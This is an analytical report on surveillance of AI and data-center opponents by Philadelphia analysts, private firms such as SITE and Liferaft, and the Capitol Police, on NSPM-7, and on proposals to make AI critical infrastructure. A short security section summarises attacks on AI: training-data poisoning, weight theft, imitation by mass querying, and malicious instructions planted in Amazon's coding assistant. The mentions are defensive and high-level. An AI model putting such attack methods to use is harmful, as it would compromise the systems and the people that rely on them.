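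He is right that the analysts did not call boycotts or complaints crimes. But a police commander who knows a boycott is legal may still send extra officers to its meetings or keep notes on its organizers after reading that it indicates an increased threat. The Philadelphia Inquirer notes that Philadelphia police have also spoken openly about watching social media to prevent looting, illegal car gatherings and gun violence. Officers can learn the place and time of a car gathering from a post announcing it, but a complaint about a utility bill gives them nothing to prevent.

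Paul Hetznecker, a longtime Philadelphia civil rights lawyer, made this objection most forcefully. He told The Intercept that the center had presented legitimate local concerns as "a breeding ground for something more sinister," and the list of indicators supports his claim. He also thought the mention of nuclear material cast doubt on the center's sources and lumped ordinary political activity with the most extreme scenarios. The same criticism applies to the summary of tactics.

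Hetznecker is less convincing about motive. He told The Philadelphia Inquirer that the bulletin was an effort to "demonize community opposition" to data centers. Nothing published shows what the analysts intended, and analysts trying to exaggerate a threat would have had little reason to admit that they lacked specific information about it. Careless analysis would also explain the three-page bulletin. His suggestion that there "may be no threat at all" also ignores the image-board thread.

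A local activist's account supports his broader claim that police have viewed dissent with suspicion for decades. Karen Feridun, who founded Pennsylvania Data Center Resistance, said that law enforcement had also spied on her campaign against fracking in the 2010s, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *You hate data centers* (2026).

The city does not appear to have responded to the bulletin since Gripp's statement, and there is no public sign that the center has withdrawn or corrected it. Kariuki (2026) reported in *What's going on with AI data centers in Philly?* that Mayor Cherelle Parker set up a task force on data centers in September. The task force is due to report by June on the advantages and disadvantages of very large data centers, which is a separate question from how the police treat people who oppose them.

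## Private intelligence firms and the campaign to make AI critical infrastructure

Police get intelligence from DHS reports, like those Philadelphia's analysts used, and from private companies that monitor websites and chat groups. One of these companies, SITE, was sending out warnings about opponents of technology in January 2025, eleven months before the Philadelphia bulletin. Other firms now offer similar services to data center operators. Separately, an advocacy group wants the president to designate AI as critical infrastructure, which would bring AI companies closer to federal security agencies.

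### SITE's bulletins

Rita Katz founded SITE Intelligence Group in the early 2000s to follow jihadist groups online. Its analysts monitor conversations among extremists and send short bulletins to paying subscribers. If a fusion center forwards or quotes a bulletin, SITE's interpretation of a chat group can end up in the files of a police force that has never dealt with the company.

The January 2025 bulletins concerned a "neo-Luddite" server on Discord, according to The New American. Discord servers are chat groups whose members usually use pseudonyms. In April 2025, SITE flagged a video by More Perfect Union, a progressive news organization, about a data center in Georgia. WIRED noted that the video did not call for violence.

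SITE may have had a reason to mention the video, such as a threat posted in the comments, but it could have described that threat to police without drawing attention to the journalists. An officer who first hears of a news organization from a company that tracks terrorists may start out suspicious of its reporters.

Katz defended her company's work to WIRED, arguing in effect that remarks that look like trolling still deserve attention. The October 2018 shooting at a Pittsburgh synagogue, in which a man murdered 11 people, lends this some support. Minutes before he began shooting, he wrote on Gab, a social network popular with the far right, that he was "going in," which readers could have mistaken for bluster.

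One reply to Katz's argument is that anonymous posts reveal little about intent. Gab was full of violent talk in 2018, and almost none of the people who wrote it went on to kill anyone. Investigators usually learn whether someone is serious from what the person does next. A forum post led the FBI to Seth Pendley, who plotted to bomb a data center, but the best evidence against him came later, when he tried to get explosives from an undercover FBI employee. Katz's argument justifies a closer look at a post that describes a plan. It is a much weaker justification for a bulletin about a whole chat group, and it doesn't justify one about a peaceful video.

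SITE became known for monitoring organizations that had already killed many people. In 2007 it obtained a video of Osama bin Laden before al-Qaeda released it. Al-Qaeda's record of killing made bin Laden's threats credible. A group of anonymous people who dislike technology has no such record, so police need more evidence before they treat its members' words as a threat.

Private reports can also make one piece of evidence look like several. Suppose SITE reports a post from the Discord server, a fusion center summarizes SITE's bulletin, and DHS cites the summary. An analyst who finds all three may think three organizations noticed the danger independently, when all of them rely on the same post. Intelligence officers call this circular reporting, and they can avoid it by always naming the original source.

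Outsiders have few ways to check a company's work. Freedom of information laws apply to government agencies, and agencies can often withhold confidential business information that companies have given them. Reporters learned of SITE's bulletins because the government files WIRED collected included copies.

### RANE, Kroll and Liferaft

In August 2026 Boguslaw reported in The American Prospect, a progressive magazine, that three other firms were marketing intelligence about opposition to AI and data centers.

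The earliest offer came from RANE, a company that advises clients on business and political risks. In March 2025 it emailed the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, which regulates the interstate transmission and sale of electricity, gas and oil. RANE offered a tailored assessment of "rising anti-technology sector sentiment" among the public and governments worldwide. The assessment would cover the causes of this sentiment, the role of misinformation and conspiracy theories in it, and its possible effects on supply chains. RANE also promised to discuss international tensions, tighter regulation and how technology companies could protect themselves.

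The offer Boguslaw quotes is for something closer to a study of public opinion, although he describes the firms as selling "dossiers" about critics, which suggests files on named people. He does not report that the commission accepted the offer. It was still a strange one to make to a public regulator, because some of the critics RANE proposed to analyze are electricity customers whose bills the commission's decisions affect, and part of the product was advice for the companies they were criticizing.

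In May 2026 RANE held an hour-long webinar on the coming backlash against technology. Its analysts talked about protests by environmentalists, labor unions, artists worried about copyright, and people who had lost their jobs or feared losing them. They also mentioned campaigners concerned about civil liberties and mental health. One analyst warned that some anti-tech and environmental groups had a history of going beyond protest to "violent extremism." The Earth Liberation Front has such a history, but the unions and artists do not. The analysts also discussed monitoring "online chatter," because movements that begin online can grow quickly. RANE did not respond to Boguslaw's requests for comment.

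Companies have long bought intelligence about their critics. In 2020 RANE acquired Stratfor, a geopolitical intelligence firm. Hackers had stolen millions of Stratfor's emails in 2011, and the emails showed that the firm had monitored critics of Dow Chemical and Coca-Cola for corporate clients. The monitoring took place years before RANE bought Stratfor, so it is weak evidence about how RANE behaves today.

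Kroll, a much larger investigations company, advertised its services to data center operators in an article on its website in June. It offered "risk intelligence" on activism, labor tensions, public controversy and "reputational events," among other subjects. The article does not identify any clients or show what they receive.

Liferaft, which is owned by the security company Securitas, published its findings in a report on 31 July, *Threats to AI Infrastructure and Executives*. Over several months, Liferaft scanned thousands of posts on social media and online forums for anger at AI executives, opposition to new data centers and complaints about the resources they use, and tracked how the hostility rose and fell.

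The only figure in Boguslaw's account is "thousands" of posts, which is weak evidence of danger. Two thousand posts could come from 2,000 people or from 50 people who post constantly, and any number of the posts could be threats. Two of Liferaft's three subjects are ordinary political complaints, which are as weak a warning sign as the complaints about utility bills in the Philadelphia bulletin.

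Liferaft's analysts warned of a shift "from personal frustration to coordinated rhetoric," which they said intelligence professionals watch because it "tracks with how movements organize." Residents also organize this way when they stop complaining alone and start sending their council the same letter. Coordination would be a useful warning sign if people were already discussing an attack, but when they are objecting to a building, it is just a sign of a competent campaign.

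All these firms have a commercial interest in finding threats. A client who reads every month that nothing is wrong may stop paying, and a false alarm usually harms a firm's reputation less than a missed attack. Customers can also tire of warnings that never come true, which gives firms some reason for restraint. Some of the demand is genuine, since the firebombing of Sam Altman's home gave executives good reason to pay for protection. The firms' commercial interest is a reason to ask for their evidence, but it does not show that they are wrong.

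Their clients also have reasons to track lawful opponents. An editor's note in *Kein Wunder*, a German translation of Boguslaw's WIRED article, puts the value of data center projects delayed or blocked in 2025 at $156 billion. Losing a zoning vote can cost a developer far more than a damaged fence, so a company may legitimately want to know who will speak at the hearing. This becomes a problem when a firm puts that information in the same report as threats of violence and someone sends the report to the police.

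Only SITE's work is known to have reached police files. Nothing published shows that RANE, Kroll or Liferaft supplied any of the disclosed reports, although their clients are free to pass on what they buy. Boguslaw writes that a peaceful July protest at the San Francisco offices of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI fits the criteria of all three intelligence firms. This is his inference, and he does not report that any of those firms monitored the protest.

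### What a designation would do

Congress defined critical infrastructure in 2001 as systems and assets so vital that their loss would have "a debilitating impact" on security, the economy, or public health and safety. Presidential directives list 16 sectors, such as energy, dams, health care and information technology. AI is not one of them, although some AI companies and their equipment fall under information technology. The American Security Project's *Securing U.S. AI Infrastructure* (2026) argues that data centers have become targets for spies and saboteurs but still lack their own designation.

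*The Invisible Backbone*, published in August 2026 by the Washington advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, is the fullest proposal for making AI a critical infrastructure sector. The group wants the president to create the sector by signing a memorandum. It would cover model developers, data centers, makers of specialized chips and the platforms that deliver AI to customers.

The memorandum would name a lead agency for AI, a role the Treasury Department has for banks. Jessica Maksimov, one of the report's two authors, prefers the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), a part of DHS that is already the lead agency for several sectors. The lead agency would deal with the companies day to day, work with them on security standards and decide which of them mattered most. The group also wants AI companies to report serious cyberattacks to the government under a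 2022 law.

An AI sector would need a forum for officials and companies. The Congressional Research Service's *Critical Infrastructure* (2026) explains that each existing sector has had one council for government agencies and another for companies. From 2006, a legal framework let the two councils meet confidentially, exempt from federal rules on open meetings. The Trump administration ended that framework in March 2025, and DHS introduced a replacement, ANCHOR-CI, in July 2026. In CyberScoop's *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector*, former officials say that ANCHOR-CI lets CISA call meetings quickly but may or may not prove better than the old system.

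Many sectors also have an information sharing and analysis center, which collects warnings from companies and shares them with the others. AI companies may get one without a critical infrastructure designation. CyberScoop reported that a senior CISA official was already discussing plans for one in February 2026.

Companies hesitate to share warnings like these that could expose them to lawsuits or embarrassment. The 2015 Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act protects companies that exchange technical data about cyberattacks. It also protects defensive monitoring that might otherwise break wiretapping rules, as CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* explains. A 2002 law goes further on secrecy, letting companies give DHS nonpublic information about the security of critical infrastructure and exempting that information from public records requests.

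The last benefit is practical help from CISA, which offers infrastructure owners free services such as scanning their networks for weaknesses, and sends advisers to their sites to discuss physical security. But by May 2025 news reports predicted that up to a third of its staff would leave. A year later, Axios' *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack* (2026) reported that former officials and industry leaders doubted whether the agency could still help companies prepare for attacks that use AI. A designation would give CISA more work without more staff.

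A hypothetical case shows how the system would treat a cyberattack and a protest. Suppose a data center operator in Ohio finds malicious software in its cooling controls and, the same week, sees a Facebook group planning a demonstration at its gate. The operator could send the software's technical details through the sector's information-sharing center, and other companies could block it by evening. The 2015 law would protect the operator if it first removed any personal information it knew was unrelated to the attack.

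That law would not cover the demonstration, because people holding signs at a gate are not a cyber threat. But a designation would not stop the operator's security manager from mentioning the Facebook group to the DHS adviser she now speaks to regularly. The adviser's response would depend on DHS's rules and judgment.

### The security case

Maksimov and her coauthor, Terrence Kelly, base their argument on attacks that ordinary computer security handles badly. An attacker can tamper with the data that developers use to train a model, and users may not notice because its answers still look normal. Spies can steal a model's weights (the numbers that store what it has learned) or imitate the model by sending it huge numbers of questions and training a rival on the answers. They may also be able to infer secrets from a data center's noise or changes in its power use.

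The paper's other main concern is that banks, hospitals and government agencies increasingly use models from the same few companies, so one compromised model could harm all of them at once. It cites a July 2025 incident in which an attacker slipped malicious instructions into Amazon's coding assistant, an extension with 964,000 installations. The instructions failed to run only because they contained a syntax error.

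Data centers also depend on outside equipment, including large transformers that are often poorly guarded and can take months or years to replace. The buildings themselves can be targets in war, as in March 2026, when Iran attacked Amazon data centers in the United Arab Emirates.

It is less clear that these dangers call for a new sector. In 2024 the Biden administration declined to create one for space systems, partly because they were already embedded in so many other sectors. AI is embedded in even more. Kelly and Maksimov reply that existing agencies already regulated the main uses of space, while no agency has comparable authority over AI, and that tampering with training data and stealing weights have no close equivalent in other sectors. This is a good argument for AI models but a weaker one for data centers, because guarding an electrical transformer is much the same job whether it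 serves a data center or a steel mill.

The critical infrastructure category also tends to expand. Between 2003 and 2006, a DHS database of important sites grew from 160 entries to 77,069, including petting zoos and water parks. DHS later improved its methods, and a narrower list of priority sites had 1,404 entries in 2021. The Mercatus Center, a free-market research group at George Mason University, has argued that nearly anything can still count as critical infrastructure under current policy. If an AI sector included every data center, a small one that stores a retailer's sales records could qualify alongside one that trains the most advanced models.

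### The surveillance objection

Boguslaw (2026) gave a very different account of the campaign in *AI Seeks Government-Sanctioned Spying on Dissenters*, published in The American Prospect on 20 November 2026. He wrote that AI industry groups had spent months seeking the critical infrastructure designation, and that it would help AI companies and federal law enforcement exchange information about US citizens. He wrote that the designation would "serve largely to step up surveillance activities" on individual critics of AI models.

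Boguslaw attributes this last claim to unnamed people who spoke to the magazine, without indicating how many there were or whether they worked for the government, the companies or their opponents. Readers therefore cannot judge whether the sources knew of a plan or were predicting what officials would do. The weaker claim, that companies and agencies would exchange more information, does not depend on these sources, because supporters of the proposal cite this exchange as one of their main reasons.

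The published proposal does not support the word "largely." Kelly and Maksimov write about foreign governments, hackers and sabotage, and they do not recommend monitoring critics. The label of industry lobbyist also fits their group poorly, since in 2025 it fought an industry-backed attempt to stop states from regulating AI. But Kelly and Maksimov do want intelligence agencies to assess risks to the AI sector and share the results with companies where the law allows. The FBI and DHS have intelligence offices that could contribute. If their analysts regarded angry residents as a risk, as Philadelphia's did, companies could receive official assessments of their opponents.

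Companies have also monitored protesters in the energy sector, which was already designated critical infrastructure. In 2016 the company building the Dakota Access oil pipeline hired a security firm, TigerSwan, to deal with protests led by the Standing Rock Sioux. The Intercept reported the following year that TigerSwan had compared the protesters to jihadist fighters and worked closely with police in several states. Two opponents of the pipeline sabotaged it by burning construction equipment and damaging valves, but TigerSwan's description covered a movement of thousands. The case shows that designation does not keep private monitoring of protesters separate from police work, though it doesn't establish that designation caused the monitoring, because the company could have hired TigerSwan anyway.

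Companies already have contact with the FBI and DHS, and the monitoring described in the documents disclosed in 2026 took place when AI was not a designated critical infrastructure sector. A designation might make that contact more frequent and give AI companies more influence over what officials worry about.

Designating AI as critical infrastructure could have a clearer effect on how officials classify crimes. DHS's definition of domestic terrorism can already cover the destruction of critical infrastructure, and the designation would leave less doubt that this includes an empty data center. Peaceful protest still would not fit the definition, which requires a crime.

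Since 2017, more than a dozen states have raised the penalties for trespassing at pipelines and other sites that they list as critical infrastructure. A federal designation would not change those lists, but state legislators could cite it as a reason to add data centers. Opponents who strayed onto company land could then face much more serious charges.

### Where the proposal stands

The president does not appear to have designated AI as a critical infrastructure sector by early December 2026. Matt Hayden, a former DHS official, told CyberScoop that he expected agencies to fight over who would lead the sector, because the Commerce and Treasury departments have taken larger roles in AI policy under Trump. Hayden and another former official, Bob Kolasky, still expect the most advanced models or the companies that make them to receive the designation eventually.

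AI may gain critical infrastructure status without a new sector, since under ANCHOR-CI, CISA's director can add individual companies to existing ones. The agency's acting director, Nick Andersen, has also said that it is moving away from broad sectors and toward the particular systems that enemies are most likely to attack, according to GovCIO Media's *CISA is Evolving How it Defines Critical Infrastructure*. That approach could protect the few data centers that matter most to national security without designating every disputed building site as critical infrastructure.

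The government is pursuing parts of the security case through steps that don't depend on making AI a new critical infrastructure sector. On 12 November Trump's AI task force discussed national standards for AI developers to report safety incidents and share information about cybersecurity. Three weeks earlier, two members of the House had introduced a bill for voluntary standards to protect AI models from foreign copying, according to MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Bill Would Task NIST With AI Cyber Defense Standards*. Congress has a more urgent decision to make about information sharing, because the 2015 law that protects companies in every sector when they share information is due to expire in December.

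## The Capitol Police intelligence note on data center grievances

In April 2026 the US Capitol Police, which protects members of Congress, sent police organizations and fusion centers across the country an "intelligence note" about opposition to data centers. The best-known attacks in the note were on a city councilman, an AI executive and a data center, rather than on members of Congress.

### The Intelligence Services Bureau

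Analysts in the U.S. Capitol Police's Intelligence Services Bureau wrote the note. According to the *Leadership* page on the force's website, the bureau gathers intelligence to help protect members of Congress and the Capitol, and shares it with officers and outside agencies. It also sends staff to joint task forces with other investigators.

The bureau was about two years old when it wrote the note, though Ken Klippenstein and Daniel Boguslaw called it "newly created" in their May article about the note. The U.S. Capitol Police were already doing intelligence work in December 2020, when their website listed no intelligence bureau and a smaller division inside the Protective Services Bureau wrote the force's intelligence reports. Manger (2023), in *Formal Statement of J. Thomas Manger*, told Congress that extra staff for this division had allowed the force to set up an intelligence bureau.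 According to Manger (2024), the formal change came in early 2024, when the force carried out a reorganization that congressional committees had approved.

The force expanded this work because it had handled intelligence badly before the attack of 6 January 2021. Its inspector general told a House committee that the force had not been updating its intelligence priorities every year as it was supposed to, according to Roll Call's *Capitol Police did not act on past intel recommendations from IG* (2021). The Project on Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group, obtained documents describing "critical errors" in the force's handling of intelligence, and its *Inside the Capitol Cops’ Jan. 6 Blame Game* reports that the force had missed warning signs.

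On 23 December 2020 an assistant director of the old division sent a colleague an assessment of the coming protests. The assessment is attached to Farnam (2020), in *1/6 Assessment*. Its markings restricted it to the Protective Services Bureau, the force's leaders and the force's governing board. Manger later admitted that the force had been poor at getting information to ordinary officers. By December 2024 it was sending them daily briefing sheets.

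Klippenstein and Boguslaw also called the bureau an intelligence agency of Congress, which is misleading. The 18 organizations in the US intelligence community, such as the CIA, belong to the executive branch, and some recruit spies and intercept foreign communications. The bureau is part of a police force and relies heavily on public posts and on threats that lawmakers' offices pass to it. In *A View from the CT Foxhole*, a 2023 interview with the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, the bureau's director, Ravi Satkalmi, complained that people hear "intel" and think of the CIA, when he meant "intel as a discipline, not intel as in the Agency."

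The bureau has close ties to the national agencies. Manger (2025) told senators that it coordinates information sharing with them. The U.S. Capitol Police job notice *Associate Director of Intelligence* requires a top secret clearance and lists worldwide terrorism among the bureau's subjects. In 2023 Satkalmi said one of his analysts was working in DHS's intelligence office and had briefed its leaders on a report the two organizations wrote together.

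### Who oversees the bureau

The bureau reports to an assistant chief, who reports to the chief of police. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Capitol Police*, the chief answers to the Capitol Police Board, which appoints the chief and can dismiss him at any time. The board's voting members are the House and Senate sergeants at arms and the Architect of the Capitol, who manages the buildings. The president is not in this chain of command. Congressional committees control the force's budget and hold hearings on its work.

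This arrangement keeps the bureau out of White House control but creates a different conflict of interest. Members of Congress oversee the force that protects them, and they also vote on the AI policies that people are angry about. They have a personal reason to want more warning of threats, and less reason to ask whether the force is watching too many of their critics. But the force guards members of both parties, so treating one party's voters as the danger would be awkward.

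The public has limited ways to find out what the bureau writes. The Freedom of Information Act does not cover the force, though Manger said in 2023 that it was close to introducing a similar process of its own. Citizens for Responsibility and Ethics in Washington, a watchdog group, used that process in 2025 to ask about the force's role in President Trump's takeover of policing in the capital. The group's *Capitol Police DC takeover request* (2025) explains why it needed the records. The force's policy requires such an explanation, which the Freedom of Information Act normally does not.

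### Inside the April note

Klippenstein attached the note to his article as a PDF. The analysts said they wrote it to inform the Capitol Police and other law enforcement about recent threats and attacks "likely linked to grievances concerning data centers."

According to Klippenstein and Boguslaw, the shooting at Ron Gibson's home in Indianapolis appears to have prompted the note. The analysts also summarized older crimes, including Seth Pendley's 2021 bomb plot, and devoted a full page to threats to Sam Altman. If that page covers the firebombing of Altman's home, they finished the note after 10 April.

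The note included at least two social media posts. One user warned that there were "thousands more rounds where this comes from", probably referring to the gunfire at Gibson's house, and that people would turn to violence if politicians kept voting for data centers. Another called threatening politicians "actually logical" and preferred that gunmen attack the Senate rather than a high school. The Capitol Police noted that neither post was an actionable threat.

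Both posts are much more alarming than a complaint about a utility bill. One is a conditional threat against politicians who vote a certain way, and the other mentions an institution that the force guards. Analysts had good reason to look into the posts, but less reason to send them to police across the country after deciding that officers could not act on either one.

Klippenstein and Boguslaw wrote that the bureau was monitoring social media content critical of data centers. That is probably true in the sense that anyone searching for threats about data centers will also read a lot of peaceful criticism. But both posts they quoted are about violence, and they did not report that the note included any peaceful ones.

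The analysts also listed reasons for opposing data centers: environmental damage, rising energy costs, lost jobs and "possible government use of AI to spy on Americans." They seem to have meant this list as background, whereas Philadelphia's analysts had treated criticism of utility bills as a sign of increased threat. Even so, the list is unlikely to reassure people who already fear government spying, because police intelligence analysts recorded that fear and circulated it.

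The Capitol Police wrote in the note that the force "is not investigating any data center-motivated threats to Members of Congress." It also wrote that federal and local AI policies were "likely to continue drawing opposition," which would add to "potential concerns" about the safety of officials.

These statements are consistent, because a danger can grow before anyone makes a threat. But the forecast could hardly be wrong, because unpopular policies almost always draw opposition and "potential concerns" could mean anything from angry phone calls to a shooting. The forecast applies the word "likely" only to the opposition, so it doesn't estimate the chance of violence. It also ties officials' safety to the amount of opposition, though nearly all of that opposition is lawful. A forecast about people who threaten officials would have been more useful.

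### Threats to members of Congress

The argument that the note helps protect members of Congress depends partly on how much danger they now face. The figures below come from the U.S. Capitol Police's *USCP Threat Assessment Cases for 2024* (2025) and *USCP Threat Assessment Cases for 2025* (2026).

| Year | Threat assessment cases | Change from previous year |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 3,939 | |
| 2018 | 5,206 | +32% |
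| 2019 | 6,955 | +34% |
| 2020 | 8,613 | +24% |
| 2021 | 9,625 | +12% |
| 2022 | 7,501 | −22% |
| 2023 | 8,008 | +7% |
| 2024 | 9,474 | +18% |
| 2025 | 14,938 | +58% |

In March 2026 the current chief, Michael Sullivan, told a House subcommittee that the force was on pace to exceed the 2025 total, according to WTOP's *US Capitol Police chief says threats to lawmakers keep rising* (2026). He was asking for the force's first budget above $1 billion, so he had a reason to stress the danger.

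The Capitol Police count "concerning statements, behaviors, and communications" aimed at members of Congress, their families, their staff or the Capitol complex as cases, and not all of these are threats. Prosecutors whom the force had hired and lent to the Justice Department consulted on 875 cases, equal to about 6 percent of the 2025 total, though other prosecutors may have handled additional cases.

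Better reporting may also explain part of the jump in 2025. In 2024 the force opened a center that takes reports day and night, and an acting assistant chief said that outreach to congressional offices was bringing in more reports. The force did not estimate how much of the increase came from better reporting.

Members of Congress do face some real danger. In January 2026 a man sprayed an unknown substance at Representative Ilhan Omar during a town hall, and Representative Maxwell Frost said that another man had punched him in the face, according to Roll Call's *As threats climb, political violence debate roils Congress again* (2026). The next month police arrested an 18-year-old who ran toward the Capitol with a loaded shotgun. In October federal prosecutors charged an Illinois man over a hoax in which members received white powder in the mail, according to Zimmermann's *Illinois man charged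 in white powder mail hoax targeting members of Congress* (2026).

Officials outside Congress also receive violent threats. A New York Times investigation, quoted in Political Wire's *Elected Officials Report Surge in Death Threats* (2026), found thousands of them against elected officials at all levels of government between 2024 and August 2026.

These figures are a good reason to protect politicians, but they do little to justify a note about data centers in particular. At the 2025 rate, the force would have opened about 4,000 cases in 2026 by mid-April, yet it was not investigating any threat that it attributed to data centers. Agents may not always know or record a motive, and someone who threatens a senator may have several. But if data centers had been an important cause of threats to Congress, the force should have linked at least one case to them.

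### Klippenstein and Boguslaw's criticism

Klippenstein and Boguslaw accused Congress of responding to public anger about AI by "spying on public opposition" instead of passing laws. They said the note contained no evidence of a threat to Congress and that analysts had padded it with an old bomb plot and threats to Altman, whom the Capitol Police do not protect. A few days later, The Intercept cited the note as part of "growing evidence" that counterterrorism officials are scrutinizing data center skeptics.

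Their objection about the lack of a threat is weaker than it sounds, because a protective force has to prepare for attacks that nobody has announced. Someone had just fired into a councilman's home days after he spoke in favor of a data center, and members of Congress also take public positions on AI. Many spend much of their time in their home districts, where the Capitol Police depend on local officers. The force had formal agreements with more than 350 police departments by the end of 2025, up from about 115 a year earlier. An officer guarding a member's town hall in a county fighting over a data center could reasonably want to know about the Indianapolis shooting.

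That argument does not explain why the note went to fusion centers nationwide or why a page of it was about Altman, but Satkalmi's ambitions for the bureau might. In 2023 he said he wanted it to become "the premier intel shop for anti-government violence, full stop," and he was discussing plans to place analysts in fusion centers around the country. That mission goes well beyond protecting Congress and would cover an attack on a councilman. It would cover an attack on a technology executive only if the attack helped analysts understand how someone might attack a politician's home.

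Satkalmi also compared violent rhetoric to a rising tide that hides the rocks, because when many people talk about violence, officers find it harder to notice the few who mean it. Notes like this one could make this problem worse. In his view, analysts already know which warning signs matter but struggle to find the person who shows them. Circulating two posts that the force itself considered unactionable does not help them find that person. Advice on protecting politicians' homes, or a description of how the Indianapolis gunman approached Gibson's house, would have been more useful.

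Klippenstein and Boguslaw overreached when they concluded from Altman's response to the firebombing that AI leaders want to control what the public says. Altman blamed "incendiary" news coverage and wrote that he had underestimated "the power of words and narratives." His words show that he thought criticism had put him in danger, but he did not ask anyone to restrict it. His views also do not explain why Capitol Police analysts wrote the note.

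No attack on a member of Congress over data centers appears to have become publicly known by early December 2026. The closest case is the alleged June plot against a White House event, whose targets included federal officials.

### The response from the police and Congress

The Capitol Police do not appear to have commented publicly on the note, or to have explained how their analysts chose the posts or whether the force keeps records on the people who wrote them. There is no sign that a congressional committee has questioned the force about the note.

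The Senate Committee on Rules and Administration discussed the bureau at a hearing in December 2024, before the note existed. According to the transcript, *Oversight of the United States Capitol Police* (2025), the committee's chairwoman, Amy Klobuchar, praised the force for creating a centralized intelligence bureau. Deb Fischer, the senior Republican, said that it must balance free speech with keeping the Capitol safe. The questions that followed were mostly about recruitment, equipment and members' security. Manger asked for more civilian analysts to do investigative work on computers, so that agents could spend their time making arrests and interviewing people. No senator asked him how those analysts should handle posts that were angry but not actionable.

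## Trump administration directives on domestic extremism and what they changed

Unlike the Capitol Police, who answer to Congress, the FBI and DHS answer to the president. On 25 September 2025, two weeks after a gunman killed the conservative activist Charlie Kirk, President Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 7 (NSPM-7), which sets out how federal agencies should pursue domestic terrorism and organized political violence. NSPM-7 does not mention technology, and some of the monitoring of AI's critics began months before Trump signed it, though WIRED described the monitoring as following the directive.

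### What NSPM-7 orders

NSPM-7 is a presidential memorandum, which tells agencies how to use powers they already have. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) concluded that it creates no new legal authority but signals that the government will use existing laws aggressively.

In the text, the White House's *Countering Domestic Terrorism and Organized Political Violence* (2025), Trump lists recent attacks, including Kirk's murder, the 2024 killing of a healthcare executive, two attempts on his own life and violence against immigration officers. He argues that organized campaigns lie behind such attacks, and that investigators should pursue the organizers and funders as well as the attackers. His main orders are these:

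| Who must act | What NSPM-7 orders |
|---|---|
| Joint Terrorism Task Forces | Investigate political violence, people who recruit or radicalize others for it, and the organizations and donors that support it |
| Attorney General | Prosecute the related federal crimes as fully as the law allows, issue guidance on warning signs, and recommend groups for the label "domestic terrorist organization" |
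| Treasury | Trace the money behind political violence and tell banks what to report |
| Internal Revenue Service (IRS) | Make sure no tax-exempt group finances violence, and refer any that do to prosecutors |
| Attorney General and DHS | Make domestic terrorism a priority for grants to police |

The task forces are FBI-led teams, many of them with local police officers as members. About 200 task forces have some 4,000 agents in total, according to Common Dreams' *Marking One Year of NSPM-7, Rights Advocates Call On Congress*. An officer on a task force can carry federal priorities back to a local department, which is one way a presidential directive could influence a fusion center.

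The "suspicious activity reports" that Treasury wants from banks concern money, unlike the police reports of the same name that fusion centers handle. A local campaign with a bank account and tax-exempt status could attract financial scrutiny even if its members had no contact with police.

The label "domestic terrorist organization" has much less legal force than its name suggests. When the State Department designates a foreign terrorist organization, knowingly giving that group money or other help becomes a crime. Congress has never created an equivalent for domestic groups, as The Intercept's *How Trump's New Counterterrorism Strategy Puts You at Risk* (2026) points out. Donors and banks might still abandon a group with the label.

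### Whether NSPM-7 targets beliefs

In NSPM-7, Trump calls anti-American, anti-Christian and anti-capitalist beliefs "common threads animating this violent conduct," along with support for overthrowing the government, extremism on migration, race and gender, and hostility toward people with traditional views on family, religion and morality. The list appears in an opening section about the threat. The orders that follow concern violence, other crimes and support for them, so their wording does not target a peaceful anti-capitalist with no connection to a crime. WIRED inaccurately wrote that NSPM-7 instructs the Justice Department to target "anyone holding" anti-American, anti-Christian and anti-capitalist beliefs.

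Critics still have good reason to object to the list. Trump also ordered the Attorney General to identify "recurrent motivations" and other signs common to groups that organize violence, so that agencies can prevent attacks. An agent who follows that order may start with someone's beliefs and then look for a crime. That would repeat the mistake of Philadelphia's analysts, who treated complaints about utility bills as a warning sign.

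The directive's vague terms make this worse. Chip Gibbons of the advocacy group Defending Rights & Dissent, quoted by Common Dreams, argues that individual agents will decide for themselves what counts as anti-capitalism. Three Democratic members of the House warned that the list could discourage lawful activism, according to IBTimes UK's *What Is Trump's NSPM-7 Memo and How Does It Target 'Anti-Capitalism'*. The directive's defenders reply that it targets violence, not ideas.

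A less famous passage matters more to data center opponents because in it Trump told the Attorney General to treat "politically motivated terrorist acts" as a priority, and his examples include trespass and civil disorder as well as assault. Residents who sit in front of bulldozers on a developer's land are trespassing for a political reason. They would not be terrorists under federal law, which requires a crime dangerous to human life, and a memorandum cannot change the law. But an agent could easily read the passage as a reason to report the sit-in to a task force.

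The listed beliefs describe most opponents of AI poorly. Even among Republicans, 63 percent told Gallup they oppose a data center in their area, according to Raw Story's *Trump brands AI skeptics 'traitors' as his DOJ threatens prison* (2026). People can object to noise or a higher electricity bill without opposing capitalism or Christianity. An anarchist who wants to burn down a data center does fit the list, but the FBI already had a category for anarchist violence.

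### The Attorney General's December 2025 memo

On 4 December 2025, Attorney General Pam Bondi told prosecutors and federal law enforcement agencies how to carry out NSPM-7. Her memo, *Implementing National Security Presidential Memorandum-7* (Bondi, 2025), focused mainly on antifa, a loose movement of militant anti-fascists that Trump had declared a domestic terrorist organization in September. Bondi gave agencies 14 days to hand the FBI their intelligence on antifa. She gave the FBI 30 days to report on a list of groups that may have engaged in domestic terrorism, and 60 days to send out an intelligence bulletin on antifa and allied anarchists.

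Bondi also told the FBI to look again at possible domestic terrorism from the previous five years, publicize its tip line and offer cash rewards for information leading to the arrest of terrorist leaders. She did not mention AI, data centers or opposition to technology.

She repeated most of NSPM-7's list of beliefs, but applied it to people who "use violence or the threat of violence" to advance them. Her examples of terrorist acts include rioting, looting and conspiracies to destroy property, but not simple trespass. In a footnote, she wrote that the government does not collect information on Americans "solely" to monitor activities that the First Amendment protects. Under that wording, an agent with any other reason to look at someone may also record what the person says.

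Thomas Brzozowski, a former Justice Department adviser on domestic terrorism, doubted the memo's reassurances. In *The Bondi Memo's Quiet Rewriting of Domestic Terrorism Rules* (2025), he argued that the memo severely weakens safeguards that followed the Church Committee, the 1970s Senate inquiry that exposed FBI campaigns against civil rights and antiwar groups. FIRE also found the memo alarming, but noted that it omits key details about what the department intends to do.

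### The May 2026 counterterrorism strategy

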